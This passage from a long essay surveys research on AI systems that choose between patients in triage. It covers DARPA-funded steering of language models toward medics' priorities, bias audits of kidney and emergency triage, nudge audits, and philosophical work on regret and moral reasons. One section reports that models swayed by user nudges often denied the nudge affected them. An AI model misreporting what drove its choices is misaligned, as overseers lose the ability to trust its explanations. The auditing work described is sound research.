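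Hu and colleagues steered the models by prompting, without retraining them. Each prompt defined an attribute and described how someone with a high or low score would act. They then added a form of weighted voting. To get a high-fairness choice, for instance, they asked the model five times with the high-fairness prompt and five times with the low-fairness prompt. An option gained a point each time the model chose it under the high-fairness prompt and lost a point each time the model chose it under the low-fairness prompt. If patient A got four votes under the high prompt and one under the low prompt, A scored 3. Patient B, with one vote under the high prompt and four under the low, scored −3, so the system chose A.

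Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model from Meta, gave the best results. Without steering, it matched the labelled answers 49.4% of the time for high scores and 50.6% for low scores. Prompting raised these rates to 79.6% and 76.1%, and voting raised them to 83.0% and 86.4%. Steering worked badly on Falcon 7B, another small model. With prompting and voting, its match rate for high scores fell from 60.6% to 46.5%, while its rate for low scores rose from 39.4% to 48.9%. Utilitarianism and risk aversion were harder to steer than protocol focus and continuing care, although protocol focus had only three scenarios.

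These figures measure agreement with labels that each scenario's author assigned and at least one other researcher reviewed. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported frequent alignment errors in the original scenarios and produced a revised set of 200 that people had checked. On this set, OpenAI's GPT-4o with a simple prompt matched high targets 88% of the time but low targets only 22%, so it would poorly imitate a medic who scored low on fairness. The paper's method, which has the model build an explicit utility function before choosing, raised the low-target figure to 68%.

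In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) give an example of how steering changes a model's choice. A car has injured a thief and a man who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. An unsteered model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers steered the same model towards high moral desert, it treated the other man first and cited his greater "moral merit", though neither patient's condition had changed.

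In a later system from Kitware, a software company contracted by DARPA, the language model no longer chooses directly. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model rates how well each option reflects each attribute, and a separate calculation picks the option closest to a target. Suppose the target is a medic's scores, 0.8 for favouring blameless patients and 0.2 for favouring her own unit. An option rated 0.9 and 0.1 is about 0.14 away from her scores, and one rated 0.1 and 0.9 is about 0.99 away, so the system picks the first.

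The system maximises resemblance to the medic rather than how well the patients do, so it differs from a utility function over patients' outcomes that gives merit a weight. If the medic scored 0.5 for merit and merit were the only factor, an option rated 0.5 would beat one rated 1.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it takes as input | How it settles conflicts | What it leaves out |
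|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | Amount, duration and probability of pleasure | Adds everything up | Rights and promises, except through pleasure |
| MedEthEx and GenEth | Scores for duties or other features, and ethicists' verdicts | Applies a principle learned from clear cases | Whatever nobody scored |
| Guarini's network | Short descriptions with verdicts | Follows a pattern learned from examples | A principle that people can inspect |
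| Leben's engine | Predicted changes in primary goods | Makes the worst loss as small as possible | Group size, unless losses are equal, and most social ties |
| Kolker and colleagues' planner | Probabilities, moral theories and their ranking | Follows the ranking, or minimises likely criticism | How serious each criticism is |
| Kitware's system | A written scenario and a person's attribute scores | Picks the option closest to those scores | Whether the person's priorities are right |

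### Whether medics trusted the machine

The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025. Kitware says this phase extends the work to cyber security and aims to let people delegate decisions to AI without supervising each one. DARPA also raised its target for how often people should prefer a machine steered towards their own attributes to an unsteered one, from 60% to 85% of the time.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a test of this in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Their slides are undated but seem to date from the second phase, since they cover work on several attributes at once. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and give results for 64.

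The researchers measured four attributes. Merit focus is prioritising patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, and affiliation focus is prioritising them by how closely they are connected to one's own military unit. Personal safety is how much priority people give to their own safety when in danger. "Search or stay" is how strongly they prefer looking for more casualties to treating the patients they already have.

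The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by systems steered close to that person's priorities, systems steered far from them, and an unsteered baseline. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. They tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations. Agreement therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

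Participants who had to choose between the steered system and the baseline chose the steered one in 85% of cases, which is the programme's goal. This is compatible with a weak correlation, because people can reliably prefer one of two systems without trusting either very much. But the programme defines trust as whether a medic would hand the decision to a machine at all. A forced choice between two machines doesn't measure that, because someone who would rather decide for herself still has to pick one.

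According to the slides, attribute scores also predicted behaviour in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties. This is encouraging because a triage questionnaire might have measured only how people like to describe themselves. A supporter of the sensitivity-based view would still doubt that one score can capture how a good medic responds to blame. Such a medic might hold a drunk driver's recklessness against him when his injuries are about as bad as his victim's, but ignore it when he is about to die.

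A machine could copy a medic's priorities perfectly, and those priorities could still be wrong. A medic who favours her own unit will probably prefer a machine that does the same, so her preference is no evidence that the machine should. The First Geneva Convention (1949) says that only urgent medical reasons justify priority in the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. Larrey held much the same view about rank and nationality. By either standard, a strong focus on affiliation is a fault, even if the machine has copied it accurately from a medic.

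Favouring blameless patients has more support. Many people would feel that something had gone wrong if the thief recovered and the man who tried to stop him died. But a battlefield medic rarely knows who was to blame, and even if she does, it isn't clear that someone should lose his place in the queue for surgery because of a theft.

The programme's defenders can reply that it is meant for decisions with no single right answer. If either of two choices is acceptable, letting a machine follow the medic's own priorities wrongs nobody and makes its choices easier for her to predict. But disagreement among experts doesn't prove that all of them are right. The experiment also included only the people who would delegate to the machine, though the wounded have at least as much at stake. A wounded soldier from another unit might trust the machine much less if he knew how it was set to weigh affiliation.

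An explicit numerical setting still has an advantage over a medic's unstated judgement. Even if an army found that most of its medics favour their own unit, it could set the machine's affiliation focus to zero.

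## Testing how a system chooses between patients

An army that sets a machine's affiliation focus to zero still has to check that the machine treats soldiers from every unit alike. A language model might infer a patient's unit from a nickname in the medical notes, and nobody could discover this by reading the setting. Testers have to give the machine patients to choose between and see which ones it picks.

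### A test procedure

In the simplest test, testers start with two patients who have the same age, injury and chance of survival, and change one thing about one of them. A system can pass this test and still have serious faults, so testers also need variations of it.

| Step | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Change one feature of one patient | Whether the feature affects the choice |
| Reverse the order of the patients and reword the question | A habit of picking whoever comes first, or a choice that depends on phrasing |
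| Offer a coin flip | A tie that a forced choice would hide |
| Ask for judgements as well as choices | Whether the system misread the patients or weighed them in an unexpected way |
| Repeat everything in fresh conversations | Whether a result is stable or due to chance |

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, borrowed a method from research on hiring discrimination and altered triage notes so that only the references to the patient's sex changed. Four language models, which they had trained further on data from real emergency departments, rated women as less severely ill than men with the same symptoms. The hospital staff whose records the models learned from may well have had the same bias. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 other details about patients,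 each in a positive and a negative version, and found that these can also lead to discrimination. A test can usefully include at least one feature that could not matter, such as whether a patient is left-handed, because a system that prefers right-handed patients is faulty on any moral theory.

Changing one feature shows that it matters but not how much. To measure that, a tester can vary one patient's expected gain until the system switches. Suppose Y is a heavy drinker and X is not, and treatment would raise X's chance of survival by 0.50. If the system chooses Y only when his gain is above 0.60, it counts X's survival as worth 1.2 times as much as Y's. If it never chooses Y, even when he would gain 0.99 and X only 0.01, it gives sobriety strict priority over survival and has the same problem with tiny differences as an absolute prohibition.

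Testers should compare the results from presenting the patients in each order before averaging them. A system that always picks the patient listed first will choose X half the time if X comes first half the time, so its average will look impartial. Testers can also ask who should go without the ventilator, and the system should name the patient it didn't pick when asked who should get it.

A coin flip is harder to interpret. A system might choose it because the patients have equal claims, because it lacks information or because it is avoiding the question, so testers should offer each reason as a separate answer. They can also add a small benefit to one side, like Helga's finger. If the system still chooses the coin flip, it may be treating the benefit as too minor to count, or treating the two choices as neither better, worse nor equal.

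A system with admirable values will still choose badly if its medical judgements are wrong. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product that advises people how urgently they need care, in 960 interactions based on 60 scenarios. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, the product underestimated the urgency of 48% of emergencies, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* puts the figure at more than half. ChatGPT Health doesn't choose between patients, but a hospital would want to know whether a similar system made such errors before asking whether it was fair.

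The same choice has to be presented many times because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A system with no preference between two patients would still choose the same one at least eight times in about 11% of ten-trial tests, but it would almost never choose the same one 80 or more times in 100 trials.

### Fixing on one trait

Hadi Hosseini, who works on computing and economics at Penn State, led two projects that used most of these steps. The earlier one, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), gave nine language models pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney, and compared the models' choices with people's choices in earlier experiments. The people had no specified medical training, according to ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), which also reports that the team presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference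 on fairness and accountability in computing.

In one experiment, models chose between the patients in each of 14 pairs. The researchers described each patient by age, number of drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependants. In nine pairs the patients differed in only one of these. Each model went through the set 60 times. Like most people, the models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. Most people preferred the patient with more dependants, and a utilitarian would agree, because the dependants' welfare counts too.

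People also disagreed with one another far more than a model's answers to the same question did. On average, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. The share of model answers that went against the human or model majority ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

To see how the models weighed several traits together, the researchers made eight patient profiles by combining age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). They paired every profile with every other and compared the models' choices with those of 289 people. People usually cared more about age than drinking, but they might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter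 drinker, whatever the patients' age or health.

Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a strict ranking of traits, in which no amount of one makes up for another. The evidence doesn't quite show that the DeepSeek models rank traits this way. Suppose a kidney would give the 30-year-old 20 more years and the 70-year-old eight. A welfare maximiser would then choose the younger patient unless her drinking or her cancer cut her gain by more than 60%, so it too might choose her every time. Testing patients aged 45 and 50 would help to distinguish a strict rule from a large weight on age. Always preferring the lighter drinker is harder to explain by life-years, because it means giving the kidney to a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drinks more. The model would have to either predict that drinking would ruin the transplant or penalise drinking for its own sake.

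The researchers also let models and people flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so often in nearly all the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more often than the other models, but still far less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models. Hosseini, quoted in ETV Bharat, suggests that people may be reluctant to accept agency, so their coin flips aren't necessarily a sign of wisdom. Somebody who flips a coin to avoid feeling responsible has a different reason from Taurek's.

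Dickerson and colleagues think a model's answers should reflect the range of human opinion, including how often people disagree or hesitate. That is sensible for a system that reports what people think, but odd as a rule for allocating kidneys. If 83% of people would choose one patient, a machine that matched them would give the other patient a 17% chance of the kidney. A lottery might be fair to her, but her chance in it shouldn't depend on how many people would choose her.

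Training on human choices made some models choose more like people. The team took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 from each person and tested them on the last ten. The most improved model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58.0% of choices before training and 76.7% after, about as good as a simple decision tree (77.6%). When coin flips were possible, Qwen's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. The trained models started flipping coins, but often not in the cases where people did. Over 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

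### Responsible, but not to blame for losing

The later project, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), asked models for moral judgements as well as choices. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, for a total of 19 configurations. In the scenarios, which came from earlier research on people, two patients need a kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habit, while Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly.

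In one experiment, Patient A had already received the kidney because of Patient B's habit, and the models and people judged how responsible B was. In another, they had to allocate the kidney themselves. Here B had given up the habit, and B's doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
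| B is responsible for the disease (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for missing the transplant (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Deciding by B's habit would be unfair (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| It is B's own fault if A gets the kidney because of it (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Kidney allocated at random | about 29% | 82.6% |

Most people (67.6%) gave the kidney to Patient A. Models in reasoning mode did so only 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7%. Two exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A and never picked at random, and GPT-5.4 mini, which chose B, the patient with the habit, in about a fifth of trials.

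Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgement and consequence, and compare it to "weak alignment", in which a model's answers match people's on the surface but not when it has to act. That description is a little unfair, because the models consistently answered that B was responsible and that it would be wrong to deny him a kidney for it. A paramedic who thinks a driver caused a crash but still treats him in his turn holds the same two views. The researchers say they are describing the difference rather than endorsing the human answer.

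Expected welfare doesn't support most people's choice of A either. Both patients have the same prospects, so saving either has the same expected value, and the formula allows any way of breaking the tie. Giving priority to people with healthy habits might encourage others to adopt them, but hardly anyone gives up smoking to improve their chances of getting a kidney. Most people seem to have chosen A because they thought A deserved it more, while the models treated the patients as Taurek or Broome would.

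The models were also more sensitive than people to whether B had known that the habit could cause kidney failure, which varied between versions of the case. The models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07 out of 7 when B had known and 2.08 when B had no easy way of finding out. People's average rating varied by only 0.41 across the versions. Someone who thinks moral choice requires attention to particulars would have expected people to respond to this difference, since it is hard to blame B for ignoring a danger that B could not easily have discovered.

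### Why the coin flips differ

In the first of Hosseini's projects, people flipped coins more often than the models did, but in the other they did so much less often. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to how the patients differed. Age, health and dependants are widely accepted reasons for a model to choose one patient over another, but if the patients differ only in who was at fault, the models don't choose on that basis.

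This can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier set of 14 pairs included patients who differed only in how much they drank, and the models mostly chose the lighter drinker. But nobody had told the models that drinking would not affect the transplant, so they could have treated it as a medical risk. In the later project, a doctor had said that Patient B's prospects were as good as A's, so drinking may have been only a reason for blame.

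The wording of the option explains little of how often the models chose it. When the researchers replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" for five of the models, the share of answers choosing the option fell only from 79.3% to 73.5%. With "decline to choose", the share fell to 59.1%, so most answers did not depend on whether the option gave both patients an equal chance, but some did.

The rest of the conversation had a larger effect. In the main experiment, a model answered questions about many scenarios in one conversation, which included its earlier answers. When the researchers put each question in a separate conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%, still about twice the human rate. After answering that it would be unfair to decide based on B's smoking, a model may be more likely to choose at random in the next scenario.

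The two projects also tested different models. The earlier one used systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the later one used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both. Developers may have trained the newer models to be more careful about treating people differently. Testing the newer models on the older pairs of patients would show how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the scenarios. For now, neither result supports a general claim that language models are decisive or indecisive about whom to save.

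### One label on a patient's record

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas compared the models with what later happened to real patients, whereas Hosseini's teams could compare them only with human opinion. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Jarrett's team took records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. They asked several models whom to prioritise, then added a single detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

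Given neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who would get worse much more often than chance. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made a model choose someone else in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These figures are the worst results for any model, not averages. The frequent-visitor description did some harm with every model and both sets of records. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm.

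The researchers described the same kind of patient either in stigmatising terms or neutrally, for example as an established patient with multiple chronic conditions. The stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Frequent visitors may really be less likely to be in danger, which would make the label useful evidence even though it misleads in some cases. But if both versions give the same medical information, a model still has no good reason to respond to them differently.

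Staff can make the same mistake. UT Southwestern's announcement, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), links the results to the stigmas that affect human assessments. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intolerance* that clinicians often use stigmatising language unintentionally and that it is known to distort other clinicians' decisions. They report that it also skews language models' decisions. A hospital that replaced a prejudiced triage nurse with a model might therefore keep the prejudice, because the model would still rely on notes written by the nurse's colleagues.

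Knowing which patients got worse is better than knowing whom most people would choose, but it doesn't settle who should be treated first. The expected-welfare formula counts the difference treatment makes, and some of these patients might have got worse no matter how soon a doctor saw them. Outcomes can show that a model overlooked someone in danger, but to show that it saved too few people, we would also have to estimate what would have happened if the patients had been seen in the other order.

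### Pushing in both directions

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, studied remarks that, unlike a stigmatising label in a patient's record, have nothing to do with the patients. They asked five families of models to choose which of two groups to save. The groups had between one and ten people each and differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. For each choice, they compared a plain question with one that nudged the model towards one group and one that nudged it equally hard towards the other. The nudges included the user's own preference, a claimed survey result and three examples in which someone had saved the smaller group.

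Nudges changed how often a model chose a group by an average of 15.0 percentage points. Repeating the question without a nudge changed it by only 1.1 points, so chance can't explain the effect.

Testing both directions also exposes biases that a question without a nudge misses. Suppose a model saves the young half the time and the old half the time. A nudge towards the young raises their share to 70%, but an equal nudge towards the old raises theirs only to 55%. The researchers measure each effect by the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing a group divided by the chance of not choosing it. The change is log(70/30) − log(50/50), or about 0.85, for the young, and log(55/45) − log(50/50), or about 0.20, for the old. The model looks impartial without a nudge, but it is more easily moved towards the young. In the real tests, 44.4% of the cases that had looked neutral showed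 a significant difference of this kind.

Some nudges had the opposite of the intended effect. When DeepSeek had to choose between five young people and six old people, it normally saved the six. When the researchers nudged it towards saving the old, it saved the young in six out of eight trials. Across all the triage tests, 17.7% of the significant effects were in the opposite direction to the nudge. Many of these came from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, where 75% of the significant effects were reversed. A hospital that tried to correct a biased model by adding a sentence to the model's instructions could therefore make the bias worse.

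The researchers then asked models whether anything had tried to influence them. In 78% of the trials where a nudge had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the nudge but denied that it had made any difference. Hosseini and colleagues also collected models' explanations. In 279 of their trials, a model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still allocated the kidney at random. In 97% of these, it acknowledged the responsibility and said it had set it aside for the sake of fairness. That may be true, but the nudge results are a reason to be careful about treating a model's explanation as proof of what caused its choice.

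Reasoning made models less sensitive to emotional appeals and to the user's preference, but much more sensitive to the three examples. A user might therefore influence a reasoning model more by giving it a few past decisions than by making an emotional appeal.

A rescuer should sometimes consider more than the number and condition of the people in danger. When Spooner shouts at the robot to save Sarah, he gives up his own claim to rescue, which is arguably a good reason for the robot to change course. If a bystander shouted that saving Spooner would make him happy, the robot should ignore him. Both remarks are short and favour one person. A tester who counts every response to such remarks as a fault will penalise a system for responding to Spooner, so someone has to decide beforehand which remarks should matter.

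### What people expect of rescuers

Public opinion is one possible guide to what ought to matter. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues described a repairman or a robot who could save four miners on a runaway train by diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person. Across two experiments, the 316 participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to divert the train, and blamed it more than they blamed the man for failing to do so. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

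Malle's case sets the number of people saved against a rule about harming people, so the apparent preference for utilitarian robots may not extend to other conflicts. Sundvall and colleagues tested a rescue, where that rule doesn't apply, and set the number saved against the victims' blame for the accident. In eight experiments with a total of 3,752 people, participants thought better of a robot for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same preference. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally culpable, participants preferred the robot to save two.

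People want a robot to count lives, but many also want it to consider who was at fault. A utility function would give the verdict they preferred only if it weighted an innocent person's survival more than twice as heavily as a culpable person's. It is unclear whether an innocent person's survival should count three times as much or thirty. To find out, a designer would need to know how people judge a robot that saves one innocent person instead of four or forty culpable ones.

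The language models that Hosseini and colleagues tested treated blame in nearly the opposite way. If one of them controlled a lifeboat and had to choose between an innocent swimmer and one who had caused the accident, it might well choose at random. Many of the people in Sundvall's survey would presumably be unhappy with that, but it wouldn't make the choice wrong. Lifeguards don't normally ask who caused an accident before deciding whom to pull out, and would have little time to find out. The medics in DARPA's In the Moment trials also had different views about blame.

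People may also expect a machine to be utilitarian but distrust utilitarian advice. Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported four studies with 2,604 people in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025). Participants trusted machines less than humans to give moral advice, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with a machine's advice expected to disagree with the machine more often in future than with a human adviser.

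This distrust is understandable, because a patient may agree with a machine's decision about one kidney and still worry that it will one day sacrifice her for five other people. But trusting an adviser is different from approving of a rescue. Someone could distrust a machine that recommended saving the larger group and still be glad, after the flood, that the lifeboat went to the larger group.

### Dilemmas as benchmarks

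A benchmark is a standard set of problems that developers use to score and compare systems. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral dilemmas for moral machines* (2022) that dilemmas make poor benchmarks. Philosophers invented trolley problems to compare intuitions and find out which features of a case people respond to, not to test whether someone gives the correct answer. LaCroix thinks a developer who scores a self-driving car by how it handles such problems has misunderstood their purpose.

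He mainly criticizes benchmarks based on the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should kill. Researchers can learn a good deal about the players from their roughly 40 million choices. But using those choices as a benchmark requires assuming that the popular answer is right, or at least close to right. A developer who trains a system to score well will then produce one that imitates popular opinion, and may call it ethical.

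LaCroix does accept some uses of dilemmas in machine ethics, and the tests of language models show why he should. We can know that swapping the order of the patients shouldn't change the answer to a dilemma, even if we don't know which answer is right. The tests change one feature at a time, as philosophers do with trolley problems, although philosophers do it to study principles rather than to evaluate products.

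A more practical objection is that the dilemmas are too simple. The tester supplies two patients, a few facts and a guarantee that treatment will work. Medical staff have a full waiting room and uncertain information, and they can ask a colleague or send for another ambulance. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out medical compatibility, logistics and regulations. Their results are therefore better evidence of a model's priorities than of how it would perform in a transplant centre.

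### Agreement with the majority

Most of these tests compare a system's choices with those of the majority of people, who can be wrong. In the early 1960s, a Seattle hospital had too few dialysis machines and asked a committee made up mostly of ordinary citizens to choose the patients. According to a 1962 article in *Life* magazine, the committee considered applicants' income, marital status, education and occupation, among other things. A system could have learned to imitate the committee almost perfectly, but hardly anyone now would say that this made the system's choices fair.

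Nearly all the human participants in Hosseini's projects came from Western countries. Survey participants are also not the people in danger, and someone who has never needed a kidney may think about the choice very differently from someone on dialysis.

Following the majority can lead to contradictions even when the majority is reasonable. Suppose three people rank three patients. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a machine that agreed with the majority about every pair would have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent.

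A test can show that a system breaks a rule the hospital has already accepted. If the hospital's policy rules out age, testers can change only a patient's age and see whether the choice changes. If the policy is to save the most lives, they can check whether the system chooses the patient with the larger gain in survival, and how often a psychiatric history leads it to choose otherwise. If the designer gave the system an explicit utility function, they can compare its choices with the ones the function implies. These tests don't require a vote on what is right, though someone still has to defend the policy.

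The cases should come from the hospital's own records where possible. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used real emergency department data because most earlier evaluations had relied on simulated scenarios or curated datasets. The number of cases also matters, because a system that wrongly changes its choice 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a mistake. An emergency department that used such a system for 50,000 choices a year would get about 500 wrong.

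## Regret, explanation and who should decide

A hospital could thoroughly test the system that allocates its beds and correct every fault, and patients could still die waiting because there are too few beds. Someone then has to talk to their families. Even if the system made the best choice available, the hospital may owe something to the patient who didn't get a bed, and it isn't obvious that a machine can provide it.

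### What remains after the right choice

The idea of a moral remainder comes largely from Bernard Williams's "Ethical Consistency" (1965). Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who thinks a meeting is on Tuesday and learns that it is on Wednesday drops the old belief and has no reason to regret losing it. Someone who wants both to stay in her home town and to take a job abroad may choose the job and still feel the loss of the town. Williams's example of a moral conflict is Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Agamemnon's agony need not come from doubt about whether he chose correctly.

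This view seems to lead to a contradiction. Suppose the robot in *I, Robot* has a duty to save Spooner and a duty to save Sarah. If a duty to do each of two things implies a duty to do both, the robot has a duty to save both. But it can't save both, and nobody has a duty to do what they can't. Williams kept both duties and denied that they combine into a duty to do both. A utilitarian would say that the robot's only duty was to choose the rescue with the higher expected welfare.

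Ruth Barcan Marcus defended conflicting duties in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) by describing a card game. Two players each turn over a card, and the rules say that black beats red and that high beats low. The rules conflict when a black two meets a red ace, but they are consistent because the cards could fall so that no conflict arises. Marcus thought a moral code could be consistent in the same sense. As Greenspan (1983) explains, she held that a doctor with two equally needy patients ought to save each of them, and that his problem isn't uncertainty about which to save. Ranking the rules in advance would not help him because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out, a single rule can produce both duties.

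A remainder doesn't require anything so controversial. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call a situation a genuine dilemma if there are strong moral reasons against every option and it is appropriate to feel torn. Their example is a soldier who leaves injured civilians to die because stopping would endanger his unit. He may be sure he is right and still have good reason to be distressed. They distinguish such cases from "ultimate" dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, and note that philosophers disagree about whether any exist.

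W. D. Ross had already taken a similar position in 1930. He thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame, and should try to make it up to the other person. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) also accepts that breaking a promise can call for an explanation, an apology or compensation even when it isn't wrong. A triage doctor can therefore owe something to a patient she didn't treat, even if she didn't wrong him.

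Gowans (1994) disagrees, arguing that wrongdoing is sometimes inescapable because we have responsibilities to particular people, and violating them is wrong even when they conflict. This explains why a remainder concerns David or Sarah and not just the number of deaths. But it would be a harsh doctrine for triage workers, who would do wrong on most shifts. Fives (2024) also objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. *How Should One Feel?* (2002) rejects the usual arguments for guilt and remorse after a dilemma, including the claim that these feelings show others our commitment to what we gave up.

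### Useful regret and fitting regret

Utilitarians can accept regret because it is useful. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that many utilitarians would want people to be reluctant to let innocent people die, because that reluctance usually leads to better consequences, even if people should sometimes override it. A doctor who feels each loss may also try harder to find another bed. Regret also helps to maintain trust. In research that Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe, a hospital director has one liver and two boys who need it, and people express outrage at someone who finds such a choice easy. A machine that chose between the boys in a fraction of a second would probably seem callous, though people couldn't tell from its speed how close the choice was.

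A convincing display of regret might be just as useful as real regret, which is a problem for this defence. Another utilitarian reply is that regret is warranted because each death is a real loss. On Chappell's account, a rescuer can be torn because she values each person's welfare separately, so she has reason to regret David's death even if her regret would help nobody.

That is a better answer, but a stranger who reads about David in a newspaper has the same reason to regret his death. In "Moral Luck" (1976), Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, and people would find it odd if he didn't. He may also want to do something for the parents. A rescuer who leaves David behind is similarly connected to his death, and the size of the loss does not explain that connection.

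Regretting what happened to a person is also different from owing that person something. Suppose the surgeon broke her promise to Ruth to save Daniel, and Ruth died. The hospital has $50,000, which it could give to Ruth's family or spend on equipment that will save a life. If the aim is to maximize expected welfare, the hospital should buy the equipment, unless paying families makes hospitals more careful or patients more trusting. Someone who thinks the hospital owes Ruth's family compensation will think part of the money already belongs to them.

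A utilitarian could support a general policy of compensating people for broken promises and medical errors, which in practice would cover most of what critics want. The two sides would still disagree about cases where following the policy did no good. Even then, it isn't clear that the critics are right, because the person the equipment would save also has a claim to consideration.

If the hospital fairly chose someone else, it should explain truthfully to the patient it passed over how it decided, and give whatever care it still can. If it broke a promise, it should apologise and try to make amends. If it made an error, it should also correct the cause.

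### Guilt as a variable

A machine can do some of this without feeling anything. It can keep the losing patient on the list, continue searching for another bed, alert a nurse that the patient needs pain relief and record how close the decision was. The planner that Kolker and colleagues built already gives each plan a criticism score, which a hospital could use to choose cases for human review. But a family that received an automatic letter saying the system was sorry would have good reason to be angry. Apologising involves accepting responsibility, so the apology should come from the people who chose and installed the machine.

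Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, roboticists at Georgia Tech, built a model of guilt for armed military robots and described it in "An Ethical Adaptor" (2009). Before firing, the robot estimates how much harm its weapon will do to civilians and their property. Afterwards, it compares the estimate with the actual harm. If the harm was worse than predicted, a variable called guilt rises, and it cannot fall again during the mission. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons, beginning with the most destructive. Once guilt reaches its maximum, the robot may not fire at all.

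This copies one function of guilt, making people more cautious after they have done harm, but lacks most of the others. The variable is a single number that isn't about anyone in particular, so it gives the robot no reason to apologise to the victims' families or help them. The robot also doesn't understand that it did something wrong.

The model doesn't represent a moral remainder either. A remainder can exist even when the calculation was perfect, but Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable rises only when the harm exceeds the prediction. The robot in *I, Robot* expected Sarah to drown, so her death would not have raised its guilt under this model.

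The restrictions would also need to change for rescue work. A military robot that stops firing usually becomes less dangerous, but a lifeboat that stopped its engine after someone drowned would let more people drown. Restricting the machine's independence would make more sense. Suppose a hospital system puts 200 patients on a waiting list and predicts that 10 will die, but 20 die. If the deaths are independent and the predictions are sound, 20 or more deaths would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such groups. The hospital could then require a doctor to approve every decision until someone finds out what went wrong.

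### Acting for moral reasons

Some philosophers think no such improvement would answer the charge that a machine chooses for the wrong reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this case against autonomous weapons in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). They first argue, much like McDowell, that nobody can turn moral judgement into a list of rules. They then argue that even if a machine could make the same decisions as a good person, it would not make them for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent needs either beliefs and desires or the ability to see a fact as counting in favour of an act, and they think a machine has neither.

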